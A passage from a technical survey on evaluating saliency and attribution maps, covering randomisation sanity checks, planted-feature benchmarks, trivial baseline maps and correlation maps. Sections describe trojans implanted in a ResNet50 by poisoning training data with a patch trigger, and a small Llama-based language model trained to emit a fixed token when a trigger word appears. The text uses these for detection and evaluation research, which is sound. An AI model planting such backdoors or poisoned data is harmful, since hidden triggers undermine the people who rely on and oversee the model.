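Even the test's critics accept that a faithful map must depend on the weights, but it should do so only through the function the network computes. Two networks with very different weights can respond to the same pixels. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that this is likely with handwritten digits because the digit is the only thing in the picture. A correct map for a random network may therefore highlight the digit too. Many ImageNet photographs also show a single centred object.

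They describe this as confounding, since the task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the experimenter uses for the test. Their remedy is to consider several tasks $t$ to which the same image $x$ could belong:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,P(t \mid x)$$

Here $S(x; M_t)$ is the map for a network trained on task $t$, and $S(x; M')$ is the map for a random network. Adebayo and colleagues in effect used one natural task per image.

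Yona and Greenfeld then built tasks in which a trained network has to ignore something visible. In one, they divided the classes into two groups and joined pairs of small photographs, one from each group, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only the photograph from the first group determined the label. A network fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77 percent accuracy. Its maps marked only the espresso, while the maps from a random network marked both halves. This was true of both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient, so both methods passed.

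Their evidence is a set of example maps without similarity scores, but it shows that Guided Backpropagation can respond to training. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) concludes that failing the weight test does not prove that a method is insensitive to weights in general. This is compatible with Sixt and colleagues' finding, because the espresso network and the random network differ in every layer. A method that ignores the last layers can still produce different maps for the two networks from their earlier layers.

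The same objection applies to the label test. A network that has memorised shuffled labels for the digits still has to use the strokes, because a background that is always black cannot help it tell images apart. Its map should therefore overlap somewhat with the original network's map.

### What survives when the top layers are random

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) dispute the premise that randomising removes what the network has learned. Several of them helped develop LRP, which does badly on the weight test, but their argument does not depend on LRP being right.

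The network can be written as $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the lower part, still trained, and $g$ is the upper part, now random. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, $f$ cannot either, whatever $g$ is. A correct map therefore gives that pixel a score of zero before and after the randomisation. In one test on VGG16, the layers above the twelfth were randomised five times and LRP maps were computed. A lake, some grass and bare skin remained unimportant in every map, while the outline of a fish and a flagstick remained visible.

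Strong activations in the lower part also tend to stay important. Suppose a unit with random weights receives two groups with the same number of inputs, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. If the stronger group's contribution is positive, the weaker group's contribution has at most about a 3 percent chance of matching or exceeding it, according to their theorem. A map may therefore keep highlighting the same regions even though the output has changed.

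Many modern networks also have skip connections, which add a copy of a layer's input to its output. After Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top of ResNet34, the 1,000 class scores were still clearly correlated with the original ones. Since the network had barely changed, a correct map should stay nearly the same.

These objections are strongest for the early steps of the test and for randomising a single layer. Once the cascade has randomised every layer, a map that still looks the same can reflect only the input, the architecture and what trained and random networks have in common.

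### Noise passes the test

The premise about the similarity measure is the weakest of the three. In each window, SSIM multiplies a factor that compares the averages of two maps $A$ and $B$ by a factor that compares their patterns. The factor for the patterns is

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B) + c}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + c}$$

where $c$ is a small constant. If $A$ and $B$ are independent noise, the covariance is zero and this factor nearly vanishes. Binder and colleagues proved that, for given averages and a covariance that is not negative, no map can do better. A method that ignores the network and returns fresh random scores each time therefore passes with the best possible result.

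To calibrate their scores, Adebayo and colleagues compared pairs of random maps and confirmed that unrelated maps score close to zero. In the weight test, a score close to zero is a pass. The plain gradient may therefore pass partly because gradients in deep ReLU networks vary almost like noise from pixel to pixel.

Binder and colleagues also compared the weight test with a removal test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, replacing the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image with blurred ones. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, roughly the reverse of their ranking in the weight test.

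Methods such as Guided Backpropagation, which change the rules for passing values backward, produce maps that align with the input. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that this alignment makes the maps look sensible to people and score well when researchers cover the top-ranked regions, but also makes them insensitive to random weights. If so, their good removal scores are weak evidence that the maps describe the particular network.

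Binder and colleagues conclude that the weight test can show whether randomisation has any effect on a map, but that its scores should not be used to rank the methods that pass. Hedström and colleagues tried to repair the test in two ways in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023), and developed both further in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test) uses repeated sampling to reduce the effect of noise. Efficient MPRT checks whether the map becomes more complex when the whole network is random, without using similarity measures.

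Averaging over samples helps if there is a stable map beneath the noise. A purely random method has no such map, and it could still pass because two averages of independent noise are uncorrelated. Efficient MPRT should detect a random method, because the method's maps are as complex before randomisation as after. But this test adds the assumption that a correct map of a random network is more complex than a correct map of a trained one.

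The original test remains in use. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, applied it to their Hindered Transformer, a vision transformer redesigned so that each class score is a sum of contributions from individual patches. The rank correlation with the original map fell below 0.5 when they randomised the final classifier, then levelled off as they randomised more layers. They infer that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The test cannot show this, because random scores would have produced an even lower correlation. The warning about randomising single layers also applies to transformers, because they have skip connections throughout.

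### Why some methods ignore the later layers

Sixt and colleagues put the case against one group of methods on firmer ground, with a proof that does not depend on any similarity measure. It concerns methods that pass only positive contributions backward, including a widely used version of LRP. At each layer, such a method multiplies the relevance scores by a matrix with no negative entries. Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, $C = c\,\gamma^T$. For any starting vector $v$,

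$$Cv = (\gamma^T v)\,c$$

so the result always points in the direction $c$. The layers near the output, including the choice of class, affect only the factor $\gamma^T v$. That factor disappears when software rescales the map for display, except that it can flip the sign.

For an example, suppose every layer has two units and uses the same matrix:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

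The relevance starts either entirely on the output for "cat", (1, 0), or entirely on the output for "dog", (0, 1).

| Layers passed | Map for "cat" | Map for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

Each layer multiplies the difference by 0.3, so after five layers the two maps are almost the same. Negative entries in the matrix can prevent this. If its rows are (1, −1) and (1, 1), the vectors for the two classes stay at right angles through any number of layers.

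To measure the effect in real networks, Sixt and colleagues started the backward pass from pairs of random vectors and calculated the cosine similarity of the results, where 1 means the same direction. They used 200 images per network, with VGG16, ResNet50 and a six-layer network. For nearly all the methods with altered rules, the similarity reached at least 0.99. The version of LRP that equals gradient times input did not converge, and neither did DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares activations with those for a reference input and lets positive and negative contributions influence each other. When they removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too, as the theory predicts.

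The proof does not cover Guided Backpropagation, because setting negative values to zero makes its backward pass nonlinear. The evidence for that method comes from experiments and from an earlier analysis by Nie and colleagues, which suggests that it tends to reconstruct the input.

One attempted fix for LRP uses the gradient-times-input rule in the fully connected layers at the top and the positive rule in the convolutional layers below. On VGG16, its maps change when the weights are randomised, but the upper layers only make whole regions stronger or weaker and cannot change which details stand out within them. A method's map can therefore change clearly in the weight randomisation test even though most of its fine structure depends little on the later layers.

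### Comparing the maps for different classes

A class test keeps the trained network and the image the same and changes only the class for which the method computes the map, so it avoids the objection that a random network is unrealistic. Sixt and colleagues compared maps for the true class with maps for a random one. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

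Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, compared the maps for the most likely and the least likely class on two photograph collections, using ResNet50 and VGG16. The average correlation between the two maps was:

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.99 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.516 |
| Gradient | 0.461 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.013 |
| Occlusion | −0.099 |
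| RISE | −0.239 |

Grad-CAM does very well here, but the comparison is easy. Users more often want to know why a network chose one plausible class over another, so *CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) compared the maps for the two most likely classes. It measured what fraction of the top 5 percent of pixels in one map were also in the top 5 percent of the other. For random maps, this would be 5 percent on average.

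For each network, they sampled 1,000 validation images and kept those that the network classified correctly. A one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences from a chosen value, then checked whether the median overlap was below 50 percent. A p-value under 0.05 counts as a pass. They tested Grad-CAM, four related methods and their own method, CASE, with these results on ImageNet:

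| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet201 | ResNet50 | VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | < 0.0001 | 1 | < 0.0001 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| LayerCAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Score-CAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| CASE | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

Grad-CAM fails on three of the four networks. A p-value of 1 means that the overlaps were mostly above 50 percent, and a tiny p-value means that they were mostly below it. Neither measures how far from 50 percent the overlaps were, so a p-value of 1 does not mean that the maps were identical.

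The good results on DenseNet201 depend on the choice of layer. When Williamson and colleagues computed the maps from the final normalisation layer instead of the last convolution, only CASE and Score-CAM still passed, and the p-values of the other four methods rose from below 0.0001 to 1. Williamson and colleagues attribute the earlier result to the last convolution, where few channels are active but those few are highly class-specific. Another explanation is that this convolution supplies only 32 of the 1,920 channels that reach the classifier, so the maps may differ because they leave out most of the evidence, including evidence that the two classes share.

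Shared evidence is also the main reason a failure is hard to interpret. Suppose a network calculates its score for "tabby" as 3 × fur + stripes, and its score for "Persian cat" as 3 × fur + flat face. Fur is the most important feature for both scores, so correct maps should overlap heavily. But if these are the only two classes, removing the fur lowers both scores by 3 and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Someone who asks why the network preferred "tabby" needs a map of the difference between the scores, which doesn't include fur because it cancels out.

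CASE moves toward this second kind of map. It takes the gradient for the chosen class and removes the part that points in the same direction as the average gradient for the three classes the network most often confuses with it. If the features are fur, stripes and flat face, and "Persian cat" is the only rival, the gradient for "tabby" changes from (3, 1, 0) to (0.3, 1, −0.9), so stripes now score highest. Because CASE is built to remove what rival classes share, it should do well on a test that measures overlap between rival classes. Winning every comparison on that test is therefore not independent evidence that its maps are right.

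Williamson and colleagues also removed the top 5 percent of pixels and measured the drop in the network's confidence. CASE had passed the class test and Grad-CAM had failed it, but their average drops on ResNet50, 0.141 and 0.136, did not differ significantly. On VGG19, LayerCAM failed the class test but caused a significantly larger drop than CASE, 0.154 against 0.132. Finding what separates two classes is evidently a different task from finding what the network's confidence depends on.

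Passing these tests is necessary for selectivity only where the two networks or the two classes rely on different features, and it is never sufficient. Multiplying every score from a perfect method by −1 would give the most important pixel the lowest score, but the reversed maps would still pass whenever the original maps did. This is because the reversal doesn't change any of the four similarity measures in the weight and label tests, or the correlation between the maps for two classes.

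## Benchmarks with planted features, and comparison with trivial maps

Randomisation tests never compare a map with a list of the right features. Researchers can write such a list if they plant a feature in the data and arrange the data so that an accurate model has to use it. In most of the benchmarks below, selectivity means the share of a map's scores that falls on the relevant pixels. If $F$ is the set of those pixels, the share is

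$$A(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |\phi_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} |\phi_i|}$$

A perfectly selective map has a share of 1. For random scores, the average share equals the fraction of the image that $F$ covers.

### Forcing a model to use the planted feature

A model may not use a planted feature if another feature predicts the label just as well. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this problem in an earlier set of dog and bird images where the background always matched the animal. A network trained on these images was accurate when shown the animal alone, the background alone or both.

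Their own construction makes the original content of the images useless for prediction:

1. Choose two bird species that a classifier easily confuses, such as the common tern and Forster's tern, and collect 1,200 photographs of each.
2. Reassign the labels. Each photograph keeps its label with probability $r$ and otherwise gets the label of the other species.
3. Alter part of every photograph whose new label is positive, by blurring it, changing its brightness or hue, adding pixel noise or stamping a watermark on it. Leave the other photographs unchanged.
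4. Train a ResNet-34 from random weights and measure its accuracy on test photographs.
5. Keep the network if its accuracy is above 95 percent, and calculate what share of each map falls inside the altered region.

A network that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. In the main experiment $r$ is 0.5, so the new label is independent of the bird and the limit is 50 percent. Two species have 200 test photographs between them, and the probability of guessing at least 190 of those labels correctly is about $1.5 \times 10^{-44}$. A network with 95 percent accuracy must therefore be using the alteration.

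The relevant region must also include places where an alteration is missing. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. A network can recognise a negative image by the empty top edge, so a map that marks this edge is correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore count every region that any alteration could have changed as relevant.

High accuracy proves that the network uses the altered region, but not that it uses only that region. For example, to detect that a patch is too bright, a network may compare it with its surroundings, which then act as a suppressor variable. A correct map of what the network uses would give the surroundings some of the score. Expecting the altered region's share of the score to be close to 1 is therefore safer for a watermark than for a change in brightness.

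### Results against the random level

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, of which about 70 were accurate enough. They tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME, a method that hides random groups of image segments and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. In an earlier version of the paper from 2021, Zhou and colleagues also gave results for individual alterations:

| Maps | Random level | Share inside the region |
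|---|---|---|
| SHAP, all alterations | 40% | 69% |
| SHAP, watermark | 31% | 82% |
| SHAP, blur | 36% | 47% |
| All five methods, watermark | 31% | 56% |
| All five methods, blur | 36% | 45% |

SHAP was the best of the five, yet on blurred images it was only 11 points above the random level. LIME was the worst, with an average share of 49 percent. Zhou and colleagues think LIME's segments usually failed to separate the altered pixels from the rest.

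They also tracked the maps during training. As accuracy rises, the network must rely more on the alteration, so the share should rise too. It rose clearly for SHAP with watermarks, but the other trends were weak or noisy. SHAP also gave larger watermarks a higher share than smaller ones, although users most need help with artefacts they would otherwise overlook.

When $r$ is above 0.5, the bird becomes partly informative and the alteration's correct share is no longer 1. Zhou and colleagues used Shapley values to calculate the minimum share the alteration should get in a perfect network. When $r = 0.8$, accuracy is 50 percent without any information, at most 80 percent with the bird alone, and 100 percent with the alteration, whether or not the bird is visible. The alteration therefore adds 50 points if it comes first and at least 20 if it comes second, which averages to at least 35 of the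 50 points, or 70 percent. The share SHAP gave the alteration fell as $r$ rose for watermarks, as it should, but not for the other alterations. This is weaker evidence against SHAP than the main experiment, because SHAP divides up the output for one image and the minimum concerns accuracy over many images.

Features can be planted in text in the same way. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. They tested networks that use attention, which assigns each word a weight when combining the words into a summary of the review. People often read these weights as importance scores. The first network reached over 97 percent accuracy, which it could only do by using the articles, but the articles received 8.6 percent of the attention, close to their 7.9 percent share of the words.

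In a harder version, the articles in one half of each review matched the label and those in the other half were random. When the informative articles were in the second half, they received 12.0 percent of the attention over 11 training runs and the uninformative articles received 12.6 percent, although each group made up only about 4 percent of the words. This may be partly because these networks mix information from neighbouring words before they apply attention, so a high weight on one word can pass on information from another.

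### Pasted objects, letters and boxes

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) claimed less about the right answer, only that a feature matters more to one network than to another. Their benchmark, BAM, has 100,000 images, each with one of ten kinds of object, such as a dog or a backpack, pasted into one of ten kinds of scene, such as a bedroom or a bamboo forest. One network learns to name the object and another the scene.

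Removing the objects cut the first network's accuracy from 91.1 to 9.7 percent, which is chance level, while the second network's accuracy rose from 94.0 to 95.5 percent. Greying out the scenes had the opposite effect. The object should therefore receive a higher score in the first network's map than in the second's.

Yang and Kim compared six attribution methods on three measures. Grad-CAM did best on the first, the difference between the two networks. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM did best on the second, which was how often the scene network's map gave a pasted object a lower score than the scenery it covered. For the third, they added a dog to an image and adjusted its pixels until the network's output was almost the same as without the dog. Most methods other than the gradient and Grad-CAM still gave the dog's region a much higher score in over 80 percent of the images.

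In another experiment, Yang and Kim pasted a dog into every image of one scene class, then of two classes, and so on up to all ten. Zhou and colleagues object that a network can name the scene without the dog, so a correct map need not mark the dog. That is true in principle, but Yang and Kim checked whether the networks used the dog. Removing it cut the accuracy on bamboo forests from 97 to 78 percent when it had appeared only in that class, but made almost no difference when it had appeared in seven or more classes. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog followed this pattern closely, while Guided Backpropagation's hardly changed.

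BAM covers only cases in which one thing at a time is decisive. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) introduced SMERF, a benchmark for networks that combine several objects. Its images are black squares of 64 by 64 pixels with up to three white objects in random places: a letter (A or B), a large box (10 by 10 pixels) and a small box (4 by 4). This gives 12 combinations, counting those without a letter.

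The labels follow one of seven rules. Two are simple, such as "positive if the large box is present". The other five involve several objects. In one, the small box decides the label if the large box is present, and the letter decides it otherwise. Kim and colleagues checked that a network had learned the rule by testing it on new images from every combination the rule covers and requiring almost perfect performance.

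A map counted as successful if more than half of its scores fell on the relevant objects. With the simple rules, most of the ten methods passed on average, but the gradient, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation and its predecessor DeConvNet did not. With the complex rules, Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT passed narrowly on average, and Grad-CAM dropped further. Only one version of LRP, under one of the five complex rules, succeeded on every combination of objects. Integrated Gradients marked nearly every visible object whatever the rule, so a user could not work out the rule from its maps.

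The large box covers 100 of 4,096 pixels, or 2.4 percent, so a method's share can be 20 times that of random scores and still fall below the limit of one half. The black background also makes the test easier for some methods than for others. If black has the value zero, gradient times input gives every background pixel a score of zero, whatever the gradient is. This probably explains part of its lead over the plain gradient. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst result fell far below one half, even with the simple rules.

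### What trivial maps reveal

The black background shows why a benchmark needs trivial maps as competitors. On a SMERF image that contains only the large box, the image itself would be a perfect map by this measure if the box is relevant. Each trivial map exposes a different way to get a good score without explaining anything:

| Trivial map | What a good score for it reveals |
|---|---|
| Random scores | The measure is easy to satisfy by chance |
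| Blank map | The measure mainly punishes high scores in the wrong places |
| Edge detector | The relevant object has the clearest outline in the image |
| Raw input intensity | The relevant object is the brightest thing in the image |

Some measures do not work for all four maps. The share is undefined for a blank map because the formula would divide zero by zero. Yang and Kim compared pairs of networks partly because a map of zeros would otherwise seem to do well. Their third measure still has a similar weakness, because it would give a perfect score to a uniformly grey map, which never changes when the dog appears.

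*XAI-TRIS*, a benchmark by Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), compares 16 attribution methods with four trivial maps: random scores, the input image and two edge detectors, called Sobel and Laplace. Its images are 64 by 64 pixels and contain T-shaped and L-shaped figures, each made of four squares. There are four tasks:

- In the linear task, one class has a T near the top left and the other has an L near the bottom right, added to the background.
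- In the multiplicative task, the figures have the same positions but are multiplied with the background.
- In the third task, a T or an L appears in a random position and orientation.
- In the fourth task, both figures appear in every image, each either lighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether the two match.

The last three of the four tasks are non-linear. In the fourth, the brightness of either figure alone is independent of the class, and only the combination of both is informative. Each task has three backgrounds (pixel noise, smoothed noise and photographs), with 40,000 images per task and background. Clark and colleagues used a linear model for the linear task, and a fully connected and a convolutional network for all four, provided that average test accuracy was at least 80 percent.

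They calculated the share of each map inside the figures and the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to move the map's scores into the figures. The second measure penalizes a score just outside a figure less than one in the far corner.

No method was best throughout, and many often failed to clearly beat the trivial maps. On smoothed noise, the Laplace edge detector beat nearly all the methods in the third and fourth tasks. It probably did well because smoothed noise has few sharp changes, so the figures provide most of the edges. Clark and colleagues advise caution about the third task, because they had to make the figures very conspicuous before the networks could learn it.

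In these results, most of the attribution methods marked the figures less exactly than an edge detector did, even though an edge detector cannot explain a network. In most cases, the methods also did worse on smoothed noise than on pixel noise, which Clark and colleagues attribute to suppressor variables in the background.

### Finding the trigger of a trojan

A blank map was harder for attribution methods to beat than an edge detector in an experiment with trojans, hidden behaviours that someone has implanted in a network. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues implanted trojans by altering a small part of the training data. For example, they put a smiley emoji patch into 1 in every 3,000 training images and labelled those images "bullfrog". The trained network, a ResNet50, then classified 95.8 percent of validation images as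 "bullfrog" when the patch was added, so there is little doubt that it uses the patch.

They then ran 16 attribution methods on images with such patches and compared each map with a mask that was 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. One measure was the L1 distance, the absolute difference between map and mask averaged over all pixels. Most methods beat an edge detector most of the time, but only occlusion consistently beat a blank map.

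The size of the patch explains much of this. It measures 64 by 64 pixels in an image of 224 by 224, or 8.2 percent of the area. A blank map is wrong by 1 on the patch and by 0 elsewhere, so its average distance is 0.082. Now take a map that gives 0.8 to every pixel of the patch and 0.1 to every other pixel. Anyone looking at it would find the patch immediately, but its distance is

$$0.082 \times 0.2 + 0.918 \times 0.1 = 0.108$$

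which is worse than the blank map. The small errors on the background outweigh the large gain on the patch because there are over 11 times as many background pixels. If the patch covered half the image, the same map would win easily, with 0.15 against 0.50.

For scores between 0 and 1, a map beats the blank map exactly when its scores on the patch add up to more than its scores everywhere else. This means the patch's share of the total score must be above one half, which is also the limit in SMERF. In the example, the share is 42 percent, which is five times the random level but below one half.

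Casper and colleagues point out that a map can be informative without beating the blank one, because a person can notice the patch even if the map does not mark all of it and nothing else. They add that the blank map is still a weak competitor, since a map that marked a single pixel of the patch and nothing else would beat it. A method that loses to the blank map puts at least half of its scores in the wrong place. This is a fault if the user needs a clean map, but a smaller one if the user only needs to know where to look first.

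The published paper uses the correlation between map and mask. The map in the example has a perfect correlation of 1, because it has one value on the patch and another everywhere else. A blank map's scores do not vary, so its correlation with the mask is undefined, and this measure excludes it from the comparison.

The edge detector was then harder to beat, and most methods struggled. According to an appendix to *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, which covers 100 images, only Occlusion beat it consistently. Five other methods, including the gradient and LIME, were modestly better on average. Occlusion has an advantage here because a trojan patch is one compact region. The appendix notes that Occlusion is known to have difficulty with very small or very large features and with sets of features.

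### Networks with known rules

Researchers can also set a network's weights by hand, instead of controlling the data and then checking what the network has learned. Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, did this for a small convolutional classifier made of logical operations. A unit with two input weights of 1 and a bias of −1 computes "and", because with inputs of 0 or 1 it is active only if both are 1. With a bias of 0 and an upper limit of 1 on its output, it computes "or". The researchers traced each pixel's influence back through these units. Guided Backpropagation had a precision of 0.70 for pixels that raised the class score, but only 0.44 for pixels that lowered it. SmoothGrad's figures were 0.70 and 0.47.

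*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) provides a collection of hand-made networks that each isolate one kind of behaviour. The table gives the mean squared error of the attributions for four of them. In the second, one feature can cancel the effect of another, as when a normal temperature is uninformative because the patient has taken a fever-reducing drug. In the third, zero is a meaningful value, as it is for heart rate.

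| Method | Weighted sum | Cancellation | Meaningful zero | "Or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 11.899 | 3.287 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.000 | 0.352 |
| LIME | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.000 | 0.064 |

Every method handles a weighted sum, so the simplest test does not distinguish between them. Gradient times input fails when zeros are meaningful, because multiplying the gradient by an input of zero gives that feature an attribution of zero. Shapley value sampling and KernelSHAP estimate the same quantity in different ways, so the large difference between them on the cancellation test is presumably estimation error.

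The benchmark also revealed a fault in the widely used library Captum. In a test with irrelevant features, Captum's implementation of DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues found that Captum applied a normalisation step to the wrong layer, and the error fell to zero when they corrected this. A benchmark result can therefore reflect the implementation more than the method.

Lee and colleagues derived the correct scores by replacing inputs with a reference value, usually zero. Other definitions of the correct scores are just as defensible when features interact, so an error of 0.010 for Shapley values on "or" may only reflect a different rule for dividing credit.

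XAI-Units also includes trained networks. In one test, shapes and dinosaurs appear on textured backgrounds, with every combination equally common. Three gradient-based methods put about 95 percent of their scores on the foreground for a convolutional network and about 70 percent for a vision transformer. Lee and colleagues suspect that the transformer attends more freely to distant patches. Because the transformer learned its rule, the lower share could be an error in the maps or could correctly show that the transformer used the background.

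They also trained a small language model, based on Llama 3.2, to answer with one fixed token whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. For a version optimised to respond more reliably to the trigger, removing one word at a time scored 1.00 on a scale where 1 is best, Shapley value sampling 0.67, LIME 0.37, KernelSHAP 0.14 and Integrated Gradients 0.04. For the other version, no method scored above 0.08. As with Occlusion and the trojan patch, the best method was the one whose procedure matched the planted feature, here a single word.

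Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) studied logical rules on a much larger scale in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*. They made 21 datasets from combinations of "and", "or" and "exactly one", and trained small convolutional networks and transformers on them. They trained 404,880 networks in total, including those retrained on masked data. About three quarters of the original networks reached 100 percent accuracy.

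Most of the datasets also contain inputs that have no effect on the label. The highest score among these inputs is a natural threshold, because any input needed for the answer should score above it. Which inputs are needed depends on their values. If "$a$ and $b$" is true, both inputs are needed to establish this, but if both are false, either one is enough. A map should therefore place at least one set of inputs that establishes the answer entirely above the threshold.

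None of the 14 methods met this requirement in every scenario. Many did worse when several inputs were needed together than when any one of several was enough. The test is strict, since a map fails if even one needed input ranks below the highest-ranked uninformative one. But the rules are far simpler than anything a network is likely to learn from photographs, and a user who keeps only the top-ranked inputs of a failed map could keep an uninformative input and drop a needed one.

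### Unnatural features, partial regions and human annotations

One objection to planted features is that they are unnatural, so a method may fail on watermarks and coloured boxes but work on real data. Yang and Kim reply that real images are harder than their test, so a method that fails the test will probably fail on them too. Kim and colleagues likewise regard performance on SMERF as a rough upper limit on performance in practice, and their results with stadium photographs support this.

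This reply mostly holds, but an artificial test can be harder in some respects. For example, LIME divides an image into segments that tend to follow visible boundaries, and these may fit a real bird quite well but a blurred rectangle badly. Zhou and colleagues suggest a use for artificial tests that avoids most of this problem. Before analysing a real model, developers should train another on similar data with a known artefact and check that their chosen method finds it.

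A model may also use only part of the planted region. For example, two letters of a ten-letter watermark may be enough to detect it. Clark and colleagues accept that a map of just those two letters would be equally correct, but whether it scores well depends on the measure. Suppose the region has 100 pixels, the network uses 20 of them, and a map gives equal scores to these 20 and zero to everything else. The share of the map's attribution inside the region is 1, which is right. But if the measure takes the 100 highest-scored pixels and counts how many lie in the region, 80 of them must be picked from pixels tied at zero, and the result could be as low as 20 percent.

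The share has the opposite weakness, because it does not penalise omissions. If the network used all 100 pixels, the same map would still have a share of 1. Recall, the fraction of relevant features that a method selects, does penalise omissions, but a method that selects every feature has a recall of 1.

Because planting features takes work, many researchers instead compare maps with regions that experts have marked as important. This tests whether a map shows what a person would use rather than what the model uses. Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, measured how much the two can differ. They studied two networks that estimate the ejection fraction, the proportion of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat, from ultrasound films of the heart. Experts had traced the outline of the ventricle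 in two frames of each film.

For each network, Han and Kim calculated the fraction of the highlighted region that lay inside the tracing. They compared this with the overlap for random maps processed the same way. To test whether the network used the ventricle, they replaced it with pixels from elsewhere in the ultrasound image and compared the change in the estimate with the change after the same replacement in a control region of equal area.

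| | Video transformer | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the tracing, relative to random maps | 3.55 | 4.20 |
| Effect of replacing the ventricle, relative to the control | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Films where neither the ventricle nor the highlighted region mattered | 62% | 13% |
| Overlap in those films, relative to random maps | 3.39 | 2.42 |

The overlap scores differ by 18 percent, while the effects of replacing the ventricle differ by a factor of three. The last row is the strongest evidence against annotation overlap as a measure. In most of the transformer's films, replacing the ventricle changed the estimate no more than replacing the control region did, yet the maps for those films overlapped with the ventricle almost as much as in the full set.

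Overlap was also a poor guide to whether the network depended strongly on the ventricle in an individual film. Han and Kim found that a film with strong dependence had a higher overlap than a film without it 52 percent of the time for the transformer, which is close to the 50 percent expected by chance, and 67 percent of the time for the convolutional network.

The networks may have used something that the experts had not marked and the maps had correctly found. Han and Kim tested this by replacing the part of the highlighted region outside the tracing. That part mattered while the ventricle did not in only 3.3 percent of films for the transformer and 4.8 percent for the convolutional network.

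The maps for each network came from a different attribution method, which weakens the comparison between the networks. The replacement test destroys the structure of the ventricle but leaves a region of similar size in the same place, so it would miss a network that relies on position alone. When Han and Kim replaced the ventricle only in the two frames that the experts had traced, the effect on the transformer was also no larger than that of the control. The other 30 frames still showed the ventricle, and the network could still derive the answer from them.

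## Correlation and statistical tests as comparison maps

The trivial maps in the previous section use at most the input image. A correlation map also uses the labels, which makes it harder to beat. Over the $n$ inputs of a dataset, it gives feature $j$ the score

$$r_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, y)}{\mathrm{SD}(x_j)\,\mathrm{SD}(y)}$$

where $y$ is the label and SD is the standard deviation. With two classes, researchers can use a t-map instead. It gives each feature its t statistic, which is the difference between the two class averages divided by the standard error of that difference. In the ordinary t-test, which assumes that the feature varies equally in both classes, the two scores are related by

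$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

For $r = 0.3$ and $n = 102$, this gives $t = 0.3 \times \sqrt{100/0.91}$, or about 3.1. With 1,002 inputs, the same correlation gives a t of 9.9, so t values from datasets of different sizes are not comparable.

Within one dataset, $t$ rises whenever $r$ rises, so both maps rank the features in the same order and have identical deletion curves. Measures that use the size of the scores can still differ between the maps. Suppose a dataset again has 102 inputs but only two features, a relevant one with $r = 0.9$ and an irrelevant one with $r = 0.3$. The relevant feature gets 75 percent of the total score in the correlation map but 87 percent in the t-map, because $t$ increases more than proportionally with $r$.

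A t-map also has a significance threshold. With 102 inputs, a feature unrelated to the label has a t-value above 1.98 or below -1.98 5 percent of the time. In an image with 4,096 unrelated pixels, about 205 would pass this threshold by chance, so a whole map needs a stricter threshold than a single test.

### Correlation with the label or with the model's output

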